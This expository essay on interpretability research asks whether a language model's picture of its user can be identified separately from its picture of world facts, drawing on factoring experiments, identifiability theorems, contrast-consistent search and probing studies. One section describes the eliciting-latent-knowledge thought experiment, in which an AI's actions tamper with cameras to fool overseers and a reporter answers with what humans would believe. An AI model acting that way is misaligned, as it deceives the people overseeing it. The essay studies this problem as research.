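The theorem gives the conditions under which a network can factor without losing accuracy, but doesn't establish whether it will. Shai and colleagues proposed the *factored world hypothesis*, that transformers tend towards factored representations even when a larger joint representation would be more accurate. They tested it on small transformers, most with four layers and activations of 120 numbers. The training data came from five hidden processes running side by side, each emitting one of three or four symbols at every step. Each of the 432 possible combinations of five symbols had its own token. The network received each token as an arbitrary number, with nothing to indicate that five processes had produced it.

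In the simplest experiment, the five processes were independent, and a linear readout recovered the correct beliefs about all five. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations. The factored form predicts 10 and the joint form predicts 135, which is below the full 242 because the last 5% of the variance is excluded. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly orthogonal. Their dimensions added up to 14 when measured separately, but together they spanned 12. Wider networks, with enough room for all 242 dimensions, still used the factored form.

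In another experiment the processes formed a chain, so that the behaviour of each depended on the symbols from those before it. The theorem still applied, because the processes influenced one another only through symbols that the tokens revealed. The network ended up using 10 dimensions. Doctors' tendency to ask about drug interactions is the same kind of harmless link.

The most informative experiment tested a case where the theorem does not hold. It replaced real tokens with random ones, with a probability between 0.1% and 50% depending on the run, and the network could not tell on seeing a token whether it was real. A real token is like an expert's remark, and a random one is like a novice's guess. If later tokens suggest that an earlier one was real, everything it indicated about all five processes becomes more credible. This means the correct beliefs about the processes depend on one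 another even though the processes never interact, so a factored representation makes worse predictions.

The networks still learned factored representations. At every noise level, their activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and spread into more dimensions only later, as training pushed the networks towards better predictions. The network trained with 20% noise still ended up close to the factored form. Networks trained with much more noise moved away from it, though even at 50% the spread of activations looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

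This is good evidence of a bias towards factoring, because the later expansion shows that the networks could learn the dependencies between the factors and benefited from them. It is weaker evidence that the dependencies were absent early on, because the analysis counted the dimensions needed for 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% could contain a faint record of them. Shai and colleagues also knew what the five processes were, which leaves open the question of identifiability, or whether anyone could pick out the right subspaces without that knowledge.

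People in a conversation respond to each other, unlike the processes in the noise experiment. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of simple simulated agents in which each one's output is the other's input. It proves that an observer who sees both outputs can keep separate beliefs about the two agents without losing information, provided those beliefs start out independent. Small transformers trained on such exchanges did keep separate beliefs. A linear readout explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct beliefs about each agent. Replacing the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different exchange moved its predictions about 98% of the way to what they should have been given the new belief, though this didn't work for every kind of agent tested.

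In the example that Ehrlich and colleagues worked out, hiding one agent's outputs raises the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22. The trained networks followed the same pattern, averaging 16 dimensions when they saw both agents' outputs and 27 when they saw only one agent's. A chatbot usually has only a partial view too. It reads what the user says about the mushroom, but not what the user saw in the woods or learned from years of picking mushrooms. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that in ordinary conversation, things the model never observes will often connect the user to the facts.

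### Two summaries and a record of the link

Complete separation therefore reduces accuracy whenever the weight of the user's words as evidence depends on who the user is. But a model doesn't have to blend its picture of the user with its picture of the facts. Multiplying the totals in the mushroom table gives 0.35 for "true" and 0.15 for "false", for both the expert and the novice. The correct probabilities are 0.10 higher for expert-true and novice-false, and 0.10 lower for the other two. A model could recover the whole table by storing 0.5 for "expert", 0.7 for "true" and 0.10 for the link between them, each in its own direction.

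The third number, the link, makes it easy to revise the estimate of the user's expertise. When the claim turns out to be false, the model divides the link by the probability of falsehood and subtracts the result from its earlier estimate: 0.5 − 0.10/0.30 ≈ 0.17. A probe could still read the user's expertise from one direction and the truth of the claim from another, and the two directions could be orthogonal. The two representations can therefore be separately readable and orthogonal without any loss of information, even though the user and the fact are dependent, as long as the model also keeps the link, which is part of neither the user model nor world knowledge.

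This arrangement makes editing harder, though. If a researcher sets "expert" to 1 and leaves the other two numbers alone, the three together imply a negative probability of the user being a novice and the claim being true, which is impossible. Once the user is certainly an expert, the link has to be zero, and the probability of the claim should be 0.9.

A model can record links between properties with relatively few numbers, as long as most links involve only two properties. Twenty yes-or-no properties have 190 pairs, so a model that tracked every pair would need 210 numbers, compared with 20 for full separation and over a million for the full joint distribution. Most pairs would need no link. For example, a user's age has no bearing on whether most claims are true unless the conversation connects the two.

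A transformer may also not need the record, because attention lets it use the user's original remark again after the field guide's verdict and recompute what the remark implies about the user. If so, it could summarize the user and the world separately at the end of the remark without permanently losing the link between them. A researcher who finds no trace of a link in the activations at one token therefore can't conclude that the model will fail to update its estimate of the user later.

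### Evidence from real language models

All these networks were small and were trained on synthetic data, for which researchers could calculate the correct beliefs exactly. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models factor too, because the saving grows with the number of factors. Early tests on language models and on more natural text support parts of this account.

Off-the-shelf language models can track beliefs about a hidden process that is new to them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by hidden processes. Linear probes on the models' activations explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs, depending on the model and the process. Replacing the belief in the activations with an unrelated one made the models' predictions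 much worse, so the models were using it. But the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. The study also doesn't test factoring, because each string came from only one hidden process.

The tracking is much weaker in text closer to ordinary prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight directions, switching between them according to a hidden rule. A model of 110 million parameters then learned from that text alone. A probe explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs about which direction was active, and its best guess was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the rule and had access to the writing model. Part of that result came from recognizing the eight styles rather than from knowing the rule, since a model trained on text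 with random switches reached 41%. Jerpelea points out that the hidden variable had only a slight effect on each word, and much of what a chatbot can learn about its user may also affect each word only slightly.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used ordinary web text to look for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B that nobody had planted. The possible probabilities for three alternatives form a triangle, so Levinson searched for groups of features that formed triangles and similar shapes. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the next word better than any of their members did alone, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Steering worked best on that group, but it worked nearly as well on a random group, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

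*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) comes closest to testing factoring in real models. It used specially written documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. Ten pretrained models carried information about how long ago each kind of switch had happened. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace for the language switch removed 84% of what a newly trained probe could learn above chance about that switch, but only 3% of what it could learn about the topic switch. Deleting the topic subspace was similarly selective. The same method worked on human-written dialogue, though the separation was less clean.

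These representations were only approximately factored. The angle between the two subspaces was about 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated ones, and each subspace contained some information about the other variable. The interaction between the two variables accounted for about 10% of the variation in average activations across their combinations, compared with about 5% expected from sampling noise alone. It is also unclear how much the models used this structure. Zhang and Marin-Llobet could reliably change a probe's reading of the language switch. They tested how only one such change affected the models' output, and it had no consistent effect specific to that variable.

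They had also designed the two schedules to be independent, so neither was evidence about the other. This is the easy case, because factoring loses no information. A harder and more relevant test would give a chatbot a remark like the one about the mushroom, then a reference that confirms or refutes it, and check whether a probe's estimate of the user's expertise moves in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Experts and novices in the dataset would have to ask about the same mushrooms, because otherwise the probe could pick up a correlation between expertise and the choice of mushroom. The test should also include messages like the laboratory result, where the reference should not change the model's view of the user.

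## Why unlabelled data cannot fix which feature is the user's

Shai and colleagues knew which five processes had produced their data, but nobody has that information for a chatbot. Suppose researchers record activations from a million conversations, but don't record who the users were or which claims were true, and then use an algorithm to separate the activations into one feature for the user and one for the world. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably do this, even with another million conversations. Features count as separable here only if they are identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one split.

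### What identifiability requires

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting θ of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if no two settings produce the same distribution of observations:

if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every possible observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂

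They illustrate this with a coin. Enough tosses will reveal its probability of heads. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" unless the number is negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. No number of tosses can distinguish these settings. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because the problem is in the model and the kind of data.

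In practice, researchers ignore differences in the order or scale of the features. A feature for the user's expertise still represents only expertise if its scale changes, but not if it is blended with medical fact. Order matters a little more here, because if an algorithm returned the right two features without names, someone would have to look at a few conversations to find out which one described the user.

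### Two bell curves and a rotation

Let u be how much a user knows about medicine and w how serious the condition they ask about is. Assume that across conversations both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they are independent. Assume also that the model stores them at right angles:

h = u × (1, 0) + w × (0, 1)

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of identical bell curves, gives two new features:

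a = (u + w) / √2  b = (u − w) / √2

The variance of a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the variance of b is the same. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence. So a and b are also independent standard normal variables. The same activation, written in terms of them, is

h = a × (0.71, 0.71) + b × (0.71, −0.71)

and these two directions are at right angles as well. Every activation is exactly what it was before, so the new description fits the data as well as the old one.

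But half the variance of each new feature comes from the user and half from the condition. A doctor asking about a cold (u = 1, w = −1) and a layperson asking about a stroke (u = −1, w = 1) both have a = 0. A researcher who mistook a for the user's expertise and raised it by one unit would raise both u and w by 0.71, making the user look more expert and the condition more serious.

Nothing is special about 45 degrees. The joint density of u and w is

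(1/2π) × exp(−(u² + w²)/2)

which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, so every rotation leaves it looking the same, and there are infinitely many equally good pairs of features. Hyvärinen and colleagues give another way to see this. Covariances determine a normal distribution with mean zero, and two measured numbers have only three of them (two variances and one covariance), while the matrix that mixes two features into two numbers has four unknown entries. For n numbers there are about n²/2 equations for n² unknowns. Statisticians have long known the problem from classical factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation.

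Correlation between the user and the facts makes the problem worse. Suppose doctors tend to ask about more serious conditions, so that u and w have a correlation of 0.5. Then u and w aren't independent, but u + w and u − w still are, so a method that looks for independent features would have to reject u and w, the correct pair.

### When the distributions are not bell curves

Real features needn't follow bell curves, and when they don't, unlabelled data can sometimes distinguish u and w from a and b. If u and w are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, a is at its largest and b has to be 0, so a and b are no longer independent, which rules them out. Linear independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover features that are independent, not normally distributed,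 and mixed linearly.

The escape closes when the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, as it may well be in a network with many layers. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take any two measured numbers, x₁ and x₂. Among all the cases with the same x₁, find the share with a smaller x₂:

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Growth charts give a child's weight as a percentile for the child's height. At every height, a tenth of children fall in the lowest tenth for that height, so height and percentile are independent. Together they determine the child's weight, so no information is lost. By this standard, height is an "independent component" of the data. But the same construction could start from weight, or from any smooth combination of the two that can serve as a first coordinate. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this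 absurd, because if independence were enough, any measured variable would count as one of the underlying causes.

In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) generalized the construction. They showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to build families of them. With more than two measurements, one ranks each new measurement among the cases that match on all the components found so far. In *Publications*, an annotated list, Hyvärinen describes the pair's 1999 journal paper as showing that the solution is highly non-unique when the data has no temporal structure. That condition matters here because conversations unfold in time.

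Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned the argument against machine-learning methods that claimed to find disentangled features without labels. Their proof reduces the general case to the rotation of bell curves:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
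2. Replace each percentile with the point at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normal variables.
3. Rotate them, using a rotation that mixes every factor into every other. They are still independent standard normal variables.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns the original distributions.

If F is the first step, N the second and A the rotation, the whole map is f = F⁻¹ ∘ N⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ N ∘ F, read from right to left. The table applies it to three conversations. Here u and w are already percentiles, so u = 0.90 means the user knows more medicine than 90% of users.

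| Conversation | u, w | Normal values | After rotation | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, middling condition | 0.90, 0.50 | 1.28, 0.00 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Expert, mild condition | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.28, −1.28 | 0.00, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |
| Novice, serious condition | 0.10, 0.90 | −1.28, 1.28 | 0.00, −1.81 | 0.50, 0.03 |

The first two conversations involve equally expert users and differ only in the condition, yet both new features change. The last two involve very different users, but the first new feature is 0.50 in both. Across all conversations, the new features are independent and evenly spread, just as u and w were. A plain rotation of the square did not preserve these properties, but this one does because step 2 first bends the square into a round cloud.

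Two possible worlds could produce exactly the same observations. In one, u and w are the true causes of the data. In the other, the new features are the true causes, and a different process turns them into the observations. An algorithm that receives only the observations must give the same answer in both worlds, so in at least one of them it returns a blend. Nothing in the data shows which world is the actual one. If we treat the new features as basic, expertise and seriousness are blends of them.

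The theorem covers independent, continuous factors. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but didn't prove one. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no properties, such as whether a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Language-model researchers later proved a separate result for such properties.

### Twelve thousand image models

An impossibility theorem for arbitrary data does not rule out methods that work on the data people actually have, so Locatello and colleagues tested the leading methods of the time on images. Each method trained a network to compress a picture into ten numbers and rebuild the picture from them. The training included a penalty meant to disentangle the numbers, often by making them independent. The researchers knew the true factors behind each picture, such as an object's shape, size and position, so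 they could score how well the numbers matched those factors.

The study compared six methods on seven sets of images, using six strengths of each method's penalty and 50 random starting points for each combination. That came to more than 12,000 trained models and about two and a half years of computing on a single graphics processor. The penalty strengths were fixed in advance, so further tuning might have improved some methods.

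The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Measures that needed no labels, such as how accurately a network reconstructed images, didn't reliably identify the lucky runs.

Reusing settings chosen with labelled data hardly helped either. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored best in one test and compared the resulting model with one chosen at random. On the same images and the same measure, but from a new starting point, the chosen settings did at least as well 81% of the time. This fell to 59% on different images, and to 55%, close to chance, when the measure was different too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*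 (2020), a longer account of this work, also stresses that the measures are not always consistent about what counts as disentangled.

The experiments used small networks trained on simple pictures, so they provide little evidence about how a modern language model arranges its activations. Their lasting effect was to change what researchers thought they had to assume. Locatello and colleagues asked that future work state its assumptions and any use of labels, and they suggested grouped examples, interaction and order in time as promising sources of extra information. Theorists of independent component analysis had already begun to explore this approach. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, most of the progress since has come from adding such information or from restricting the kinds of mixing allowed.

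### Searching a language model for what it knows

Researchers ran into the same problem when looking for truth inside language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false. They preferred not to use labels, because people can't always supply correct ones. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies instead on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They argued that few features other than truth were likely to obey such a rule inside a language model.

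The method takes a question such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". It records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that a probe can't simply read the last word. Finally it trains a linear probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing

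loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, since otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero. Neither term uses the correct answers to the questions.

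Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the questions, probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for a general bias towards one reply, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When prompts to one model, UnifiedQA, began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to have found something closer to what the model had learned than to the answers it gave.

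The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two classes means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. They also suggested a way to identify the "yes" class without labels. Deciding which class is which is the ordinary problem of naming a feature, and one labelled question could often resolve it.

More fundamentally, the objective does not determine which feature the method finds. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the objective perfectly. Let h be any such property, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term depends on the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is always 0, so this term is 0 too. The total loss is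 therefore 0, the lowest possible value.

Suppose a user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia asks the question above. At least three probes then do equally well.

| What the probe tracks | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether this user thinks the answer is yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question has an even number of words | 1 | 0 | 0 |

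The user's beliefs pass the test for the same reason the facts do. Someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will usually reject the claim that it isn't, so a mistaken belief is as consistent as a correct one.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to match any other way of sorting the questions into yes and no by replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus their values wherever the two disagree. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues adjust the second term of the loss so that it treats probabilities near 1 and near 0 alike, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02. So for any probe for truth, there is a probe for the user's beliefs with the same loss.

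Both theorems concern probes that exist in theory. A linear probe may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of words, and even if it could, training might never find that probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. What the method finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations, and that has to be tested by experiment.

### Probes that found Alice's opinion

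Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods, which don't use the consistency rule, on three language models. One of the simpler methods takes the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, and the other sorts those differences into two clusters.

In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, all the methods had judged the reviews well before this change, but their accuracy then fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods now sorted prompts by their last word, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some perfectly. The contrast-consistent probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

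A more realistic version replaced the stray words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after the review it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's tone badly. The activations still reflected the tone, as they fell into two large groups by Alice's opinion and into smaller groups by tone within each. A probe trained with labels also predicted the tone well, although the researchers measured its accuracy on its own training examples, which weakens this result.

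Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of the user and the world. A user who writes "I think it's positive" puts the same kind of information into the prompt as Alice's opinion does, although Alice isn't the user. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe might have tracked Alice's opinion, or whether the word that ended the prompt, "positive" or "negative", also appeared earlier in the text. Either would produce these results, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a representation of Alice's beliefs.

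A further experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the case in question. The model had to identify which of two topics a short text was about. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while on other topics they were generally accurate. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. This is better evidence that an unlabelled method can pick up a character's point of view, but the effect is less regular.

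The results varied with the model. A single mention of Alice's opinion had little effect on FLAN-T5-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers used five mentions to get a clear effect. The model also answered accurately in the experiment where the opinion was implied. Chatbots have had far more training of this sort, and these experiments don't show how that changes their activations. A user's opinion may stand out less, or it may stand out more because chatbots have reason to attend to users' opinions.

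Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search and the simplest method agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. That suggests the consistency rule contributed little, and that the success Burns and colleagues reported came mostly from pairing "Yes" with "No" and finding the most prominent difference. That difference matches the right answer on many ordinary test questions, but it may not when a prompt contains someone's opinion.

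Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter rules, such as requiring a probe to respect "and" and "or" as well as "not", would be enough, because another person's beliefs can satisfy those rules too. Burns had suggested in 2022 that only a few features would pass such tests, so researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the list could be long, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people is useful to a model trained on internet text. Burns's suggestion looks more practical for separating one user's beliefs from the facts, because researchers can gather a few questions on which the user is known to be wrong and check which candidate feature matches the user's beliefs.

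### A reporter of the truth and a simulator of belief

We don't always have questions that people are known to get wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which there are none. An AI predicts what cameras will show if it takes various actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looked fine while something terrible happened. The AI may have information about the tampering, because it has to predict what the cameras will show.

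In the main example, the cameras watch a diamond. The designers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People write the training answers for situations simple enough for them to understand. The reporter can get every training question right in two ways. It can translate the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, or it can answer with what a person watching the video would believe. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator. Both have the same training loss. They give different answers only when a thief leaves behind a convincing picture of the diamond, and by assumption the training data contains no such case.

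This differs from the earlier failures because the reporter does have labels. But in every labelled case the person's belief matches the truth, so the labels fit both. Similarly, a probe trained only on users who were right about everything would score perfectly, but nobody could tell whether it read the facts or the users' opinions until a user made a mistake.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals from the public, describes one attempt to favor a reporter that translates the predictor's information over one that simulates a person. A human simulator uses only what a person could see, so its answers should depend less on the rest of the predictor's internal state. Designers might therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary more with that state. But a simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. Where the video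 left room for doubt, it would randomly pick one of the possibilities a person would consider, so its answers would vary more without being more informative. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, then simulating a person with these random choices is also simpler than translating, so a preference for simple reporters wouldn't exclude it.

Another post, *two challenges for elk*, raises the difficulty of distinguishing a system's beliefs from its other representations. A chatbot's representation of its user's beliefs is one of these others. On most everyday subjects, that representation will match the facts, because most users know what country they live in and what day comes after Monday.

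Christiano and colleagues worried about future systems whose information people can't check. In a study of users and capital cities, the problem is easy to fix, since anyone can write messages from people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia. The thought experiment mainly shows that the labelled data has to include cases in which the user is wrong.

### What labels and interventions can settle

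These results concern what an outsider can infer from unlabelled activations, and none of them shows that a trained model mixes its picture of the user with its picture of the world. In the example of the two bell curves, the model stored expertise and seriousness in completely separate directions, but an outsider could not identify those directions from the unlabelled activations alone.

A single labelled comparison can remove this ambiguity. Suppose researchers write pairs of messages that ask about the same condition, one from a doctor and one from a layperson, so that u differs by 2 and w doesn't differ. The average difference between the activations is then (2, 0), which is the direction for expertise. In terms of a and b, the same difference is (1.41, 1.41). Both features have moved although only the user changed, so neither can be a feature for the condition. In this two-dimensional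 case, the comparison fixes the angle of rotation. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and the pairs will never match perfectly, so the same method needs more comparisons.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence because they test how later layers use the activations. Rotating the axes used to describe the activations does not change how those layers respond. Suppose one later layer sets the reply's technical level from u alone, and another sets the urgency of its advice from w alone. Adding to the activation along (1, 0) makes the reply more technical but no more urgent, while adding along (0.71, 0.71) changes both. The two descriptions fit the recorded activations equally well, but only one matches how the network uses them. An intervention could instead show that a later layer responds to u + w as a single quantity. The network would then be combining the user and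 the condition, and no choice of axes would change that.

Training can also favour cleanly separated features without labels, as it did in Shai and colleagues' small transformers. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern single observations without order in time and allow any smooth function to mix the underlying factors. A transformer reads long sequences, and its architecture and training make some solutions much easier to reach than others. But if an algorithm finds a feature in a chatbot's activations and a researcher names it "the user's expertise", the name is a guess until someone varies the expertise and the facts independently and checks which one the feature follows.

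Labels for what the user believes are easier to get than labels for what the model knows, because researchers can write the messages and decide what each imagined user believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows. If a probe is trained on capital cities, its labels will be correct, and the model has very likely learned the same facts. On a question that divides specialists, the labels would record the opinion of whoever wrote them, and a probe that fitted them might be tracking that opinion rather than what the model knows.

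## What extra information makes the two recoverable

Labels identify a direction for the user only if the labelled groups ask about the same things, and in ordinary conversations they usually don't. Retired people ask about pensions more often than other people, so comparing a model's activations for retired and working users partly measures the topic. Several theorems show what kinds of extra data solve this problem, though conversations can violate the assumptions of each.

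### Retired users and pensions

Suppose a model adds a vector u to its activation if the user is retired, and a vector w if the question is about pensions. If 80% of retired users and 20% of others ask about pensions, the average activation is u + 0.8w for retired users and 0.2w for the others. The difference of means is

(u + 0.8w) − 0.2w = u + 0.6w

With u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), this is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the true direction. Steering with this vector would make the model treat the user as retired, but would also push it towards the subject of pensions. The model stores the user and the topic at right angles, but a researcher might conclude that it mixes them up, because the comparison produced a mixed vector. If half of the users are retired, the same method gives w + 0.6u for the topic, so the two estimated directions are only 28 degrees apart.

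Balanced data make the two separable. If a retired user and a working user ask the same question, w cancels and the difference is u. This also works without matched pairs if the same share of each group asks about pensions. If the share is half, the difference of means is (u + 0.5w) − 0.5w = u. With unbalanced records, researchers can use regression to fit both labels at once, which estimates the effect of retirement with the topic held constant. Regression works if retirement and topic don't always go together and their effects add up.

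Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, measured this kind of confounding in a model that matches images with text. They estimated directions for 256 visual concepts, first from differences of means and then by regression on all the labels together. Regression reduced the typical overlap between two directions from 0.171 to 0.111, on a scale where 0 means right angles. So about a third of the overlap came from concepts that tend to appear together in pictures. The rest may be real or may come from unlabelled concepts, which the regression can't control for.

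The confounded directions were nevertheless better at detecting concepts. They had a 0.91 chance of ranking a picture that contains a concept above one that doesn't, compared with 0.87 for the directions from Zhou and Gerych's full method, which also trains a small add-on network to push the directions apart. A correlated concept can help with detection. For example, if most people who ask about pensions are retired, the topic helps a probe predict who is retired. The direction that is most accurate on ordinary conversations can therefore be the wrong one.

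A similar problem affects steering vectors for reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that judged whether one sentence contradicted another. Nearly all their correct answers were "contradiction", and nearly all their wrong answers were "entailment". A vector built by subtracting the failures from the successes would therefore capture a preference for one of the two words. The paper lists balancing the classes before subtracting as one remedy.

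### Correlated factors, with and without labels

An algorithm trained without labels on correlated data can learn the wrong features even when it fits the data perfectly. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 image models, most of them on pictures in which two factors were correlated, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, the models typically learned one feature that tracked size and angle increasing together, and another that tracked one increasing as the other decreased. These are the blends u + w and u − w from the example of the correlated bell curves. On a measure of how hard two factors are to tell apart, the correlated pair scored 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair.

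Träuble and colleagues proved that better training would not fix this in models that assume their features are independent. If the true factors are correlated, any such model that matches the data perfectly has to blend them, because a model with one feature per factor would also generate combinations that the data lack. In the pensions example, that unblended model would predict that working users ask about pensions as often as retired ones. Language models don't assume that their features are independent, but a method for splitting up their activations might.

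A little extra information helped a lot. With 100 labelled pictures, a simple correction cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it cut the score only to 0.15. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor worked better still, and often separated the factors perfectly. These pairs preserved the correlation, so size changed only as much as was normal for that viewing angle. This is encouraging for chatbot research because it suggests that the pairs need not include highly unusual users.

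When measurements are noisy, labels alone are not always enough to separate the two. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two factors whose correlation is 0.8. Suppose the factors are a user's age and how closely the question concerns retirement, and that an activation contains a noisy reading of each. The best linear estimate of age is then 0.81 times the age reading plus 0.14 times the topic reading. The topic reading helps because the age reading is unreliable. This estimate and the corresponding one for topic together explain 91.9% of the variation in the factors, but only 87.6% in new data where age and topic are unrelated.

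Forcing the two estimates to be independent made them less accurate. They explained 69.8% of the variation in the original data and 65.0% in the new data. Funke and colleagues instead required the estimates to be independent only once the true value of one factor is known. This version explained 90.9% in both cases. A probe that reads the user's age should therefore be tested for whether its errors depend on the topic among users of the same age. If age correlates with the topic, the probe's readings should too.

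### A recorded side variable

One way to make hidden features identifiable is to record something else that changes their distribution. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved this for a broad class of models. Suppose a chatbot runs on several websites, including a clinic's, a school's and a shop's, and researchers record which site each conversation came from. If s is the site and z₁ and z₂ are the hidden features, such as the user's medical expertise and the seriousness of the condition, the main assumption is

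P(z₁, z₂ | s) = P(z₁ | s) × P(z₂ | s)

The features must be independent within each site, though they may be correlated across the whole set of conversations. Different feature values must also produce different activations, apart from noise. With n features, each having a distribution with k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 sites whose parameters vary in sufficiently different ways. For two features with bell-curve distributions whose means and variances both change, that is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 sites. Under some further technical conditions, the data then determine the features except for their order and the scale of each, which may be stretched unevenly.

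The variances matter because of the rotation problem. If both features follow bell curves with a variance of 1 on every site and only the means differ, each site's conversations still form a round cloud, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can't be removed. Suppose instead that expertise has a variance of 4 on the clinic's site, where doctors and patients both write, while seriousness has a variance of 1. The rotated features (u + w)/√2 and (u − w)/√2 have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 there, so they are not independent within the site, which rules them out.

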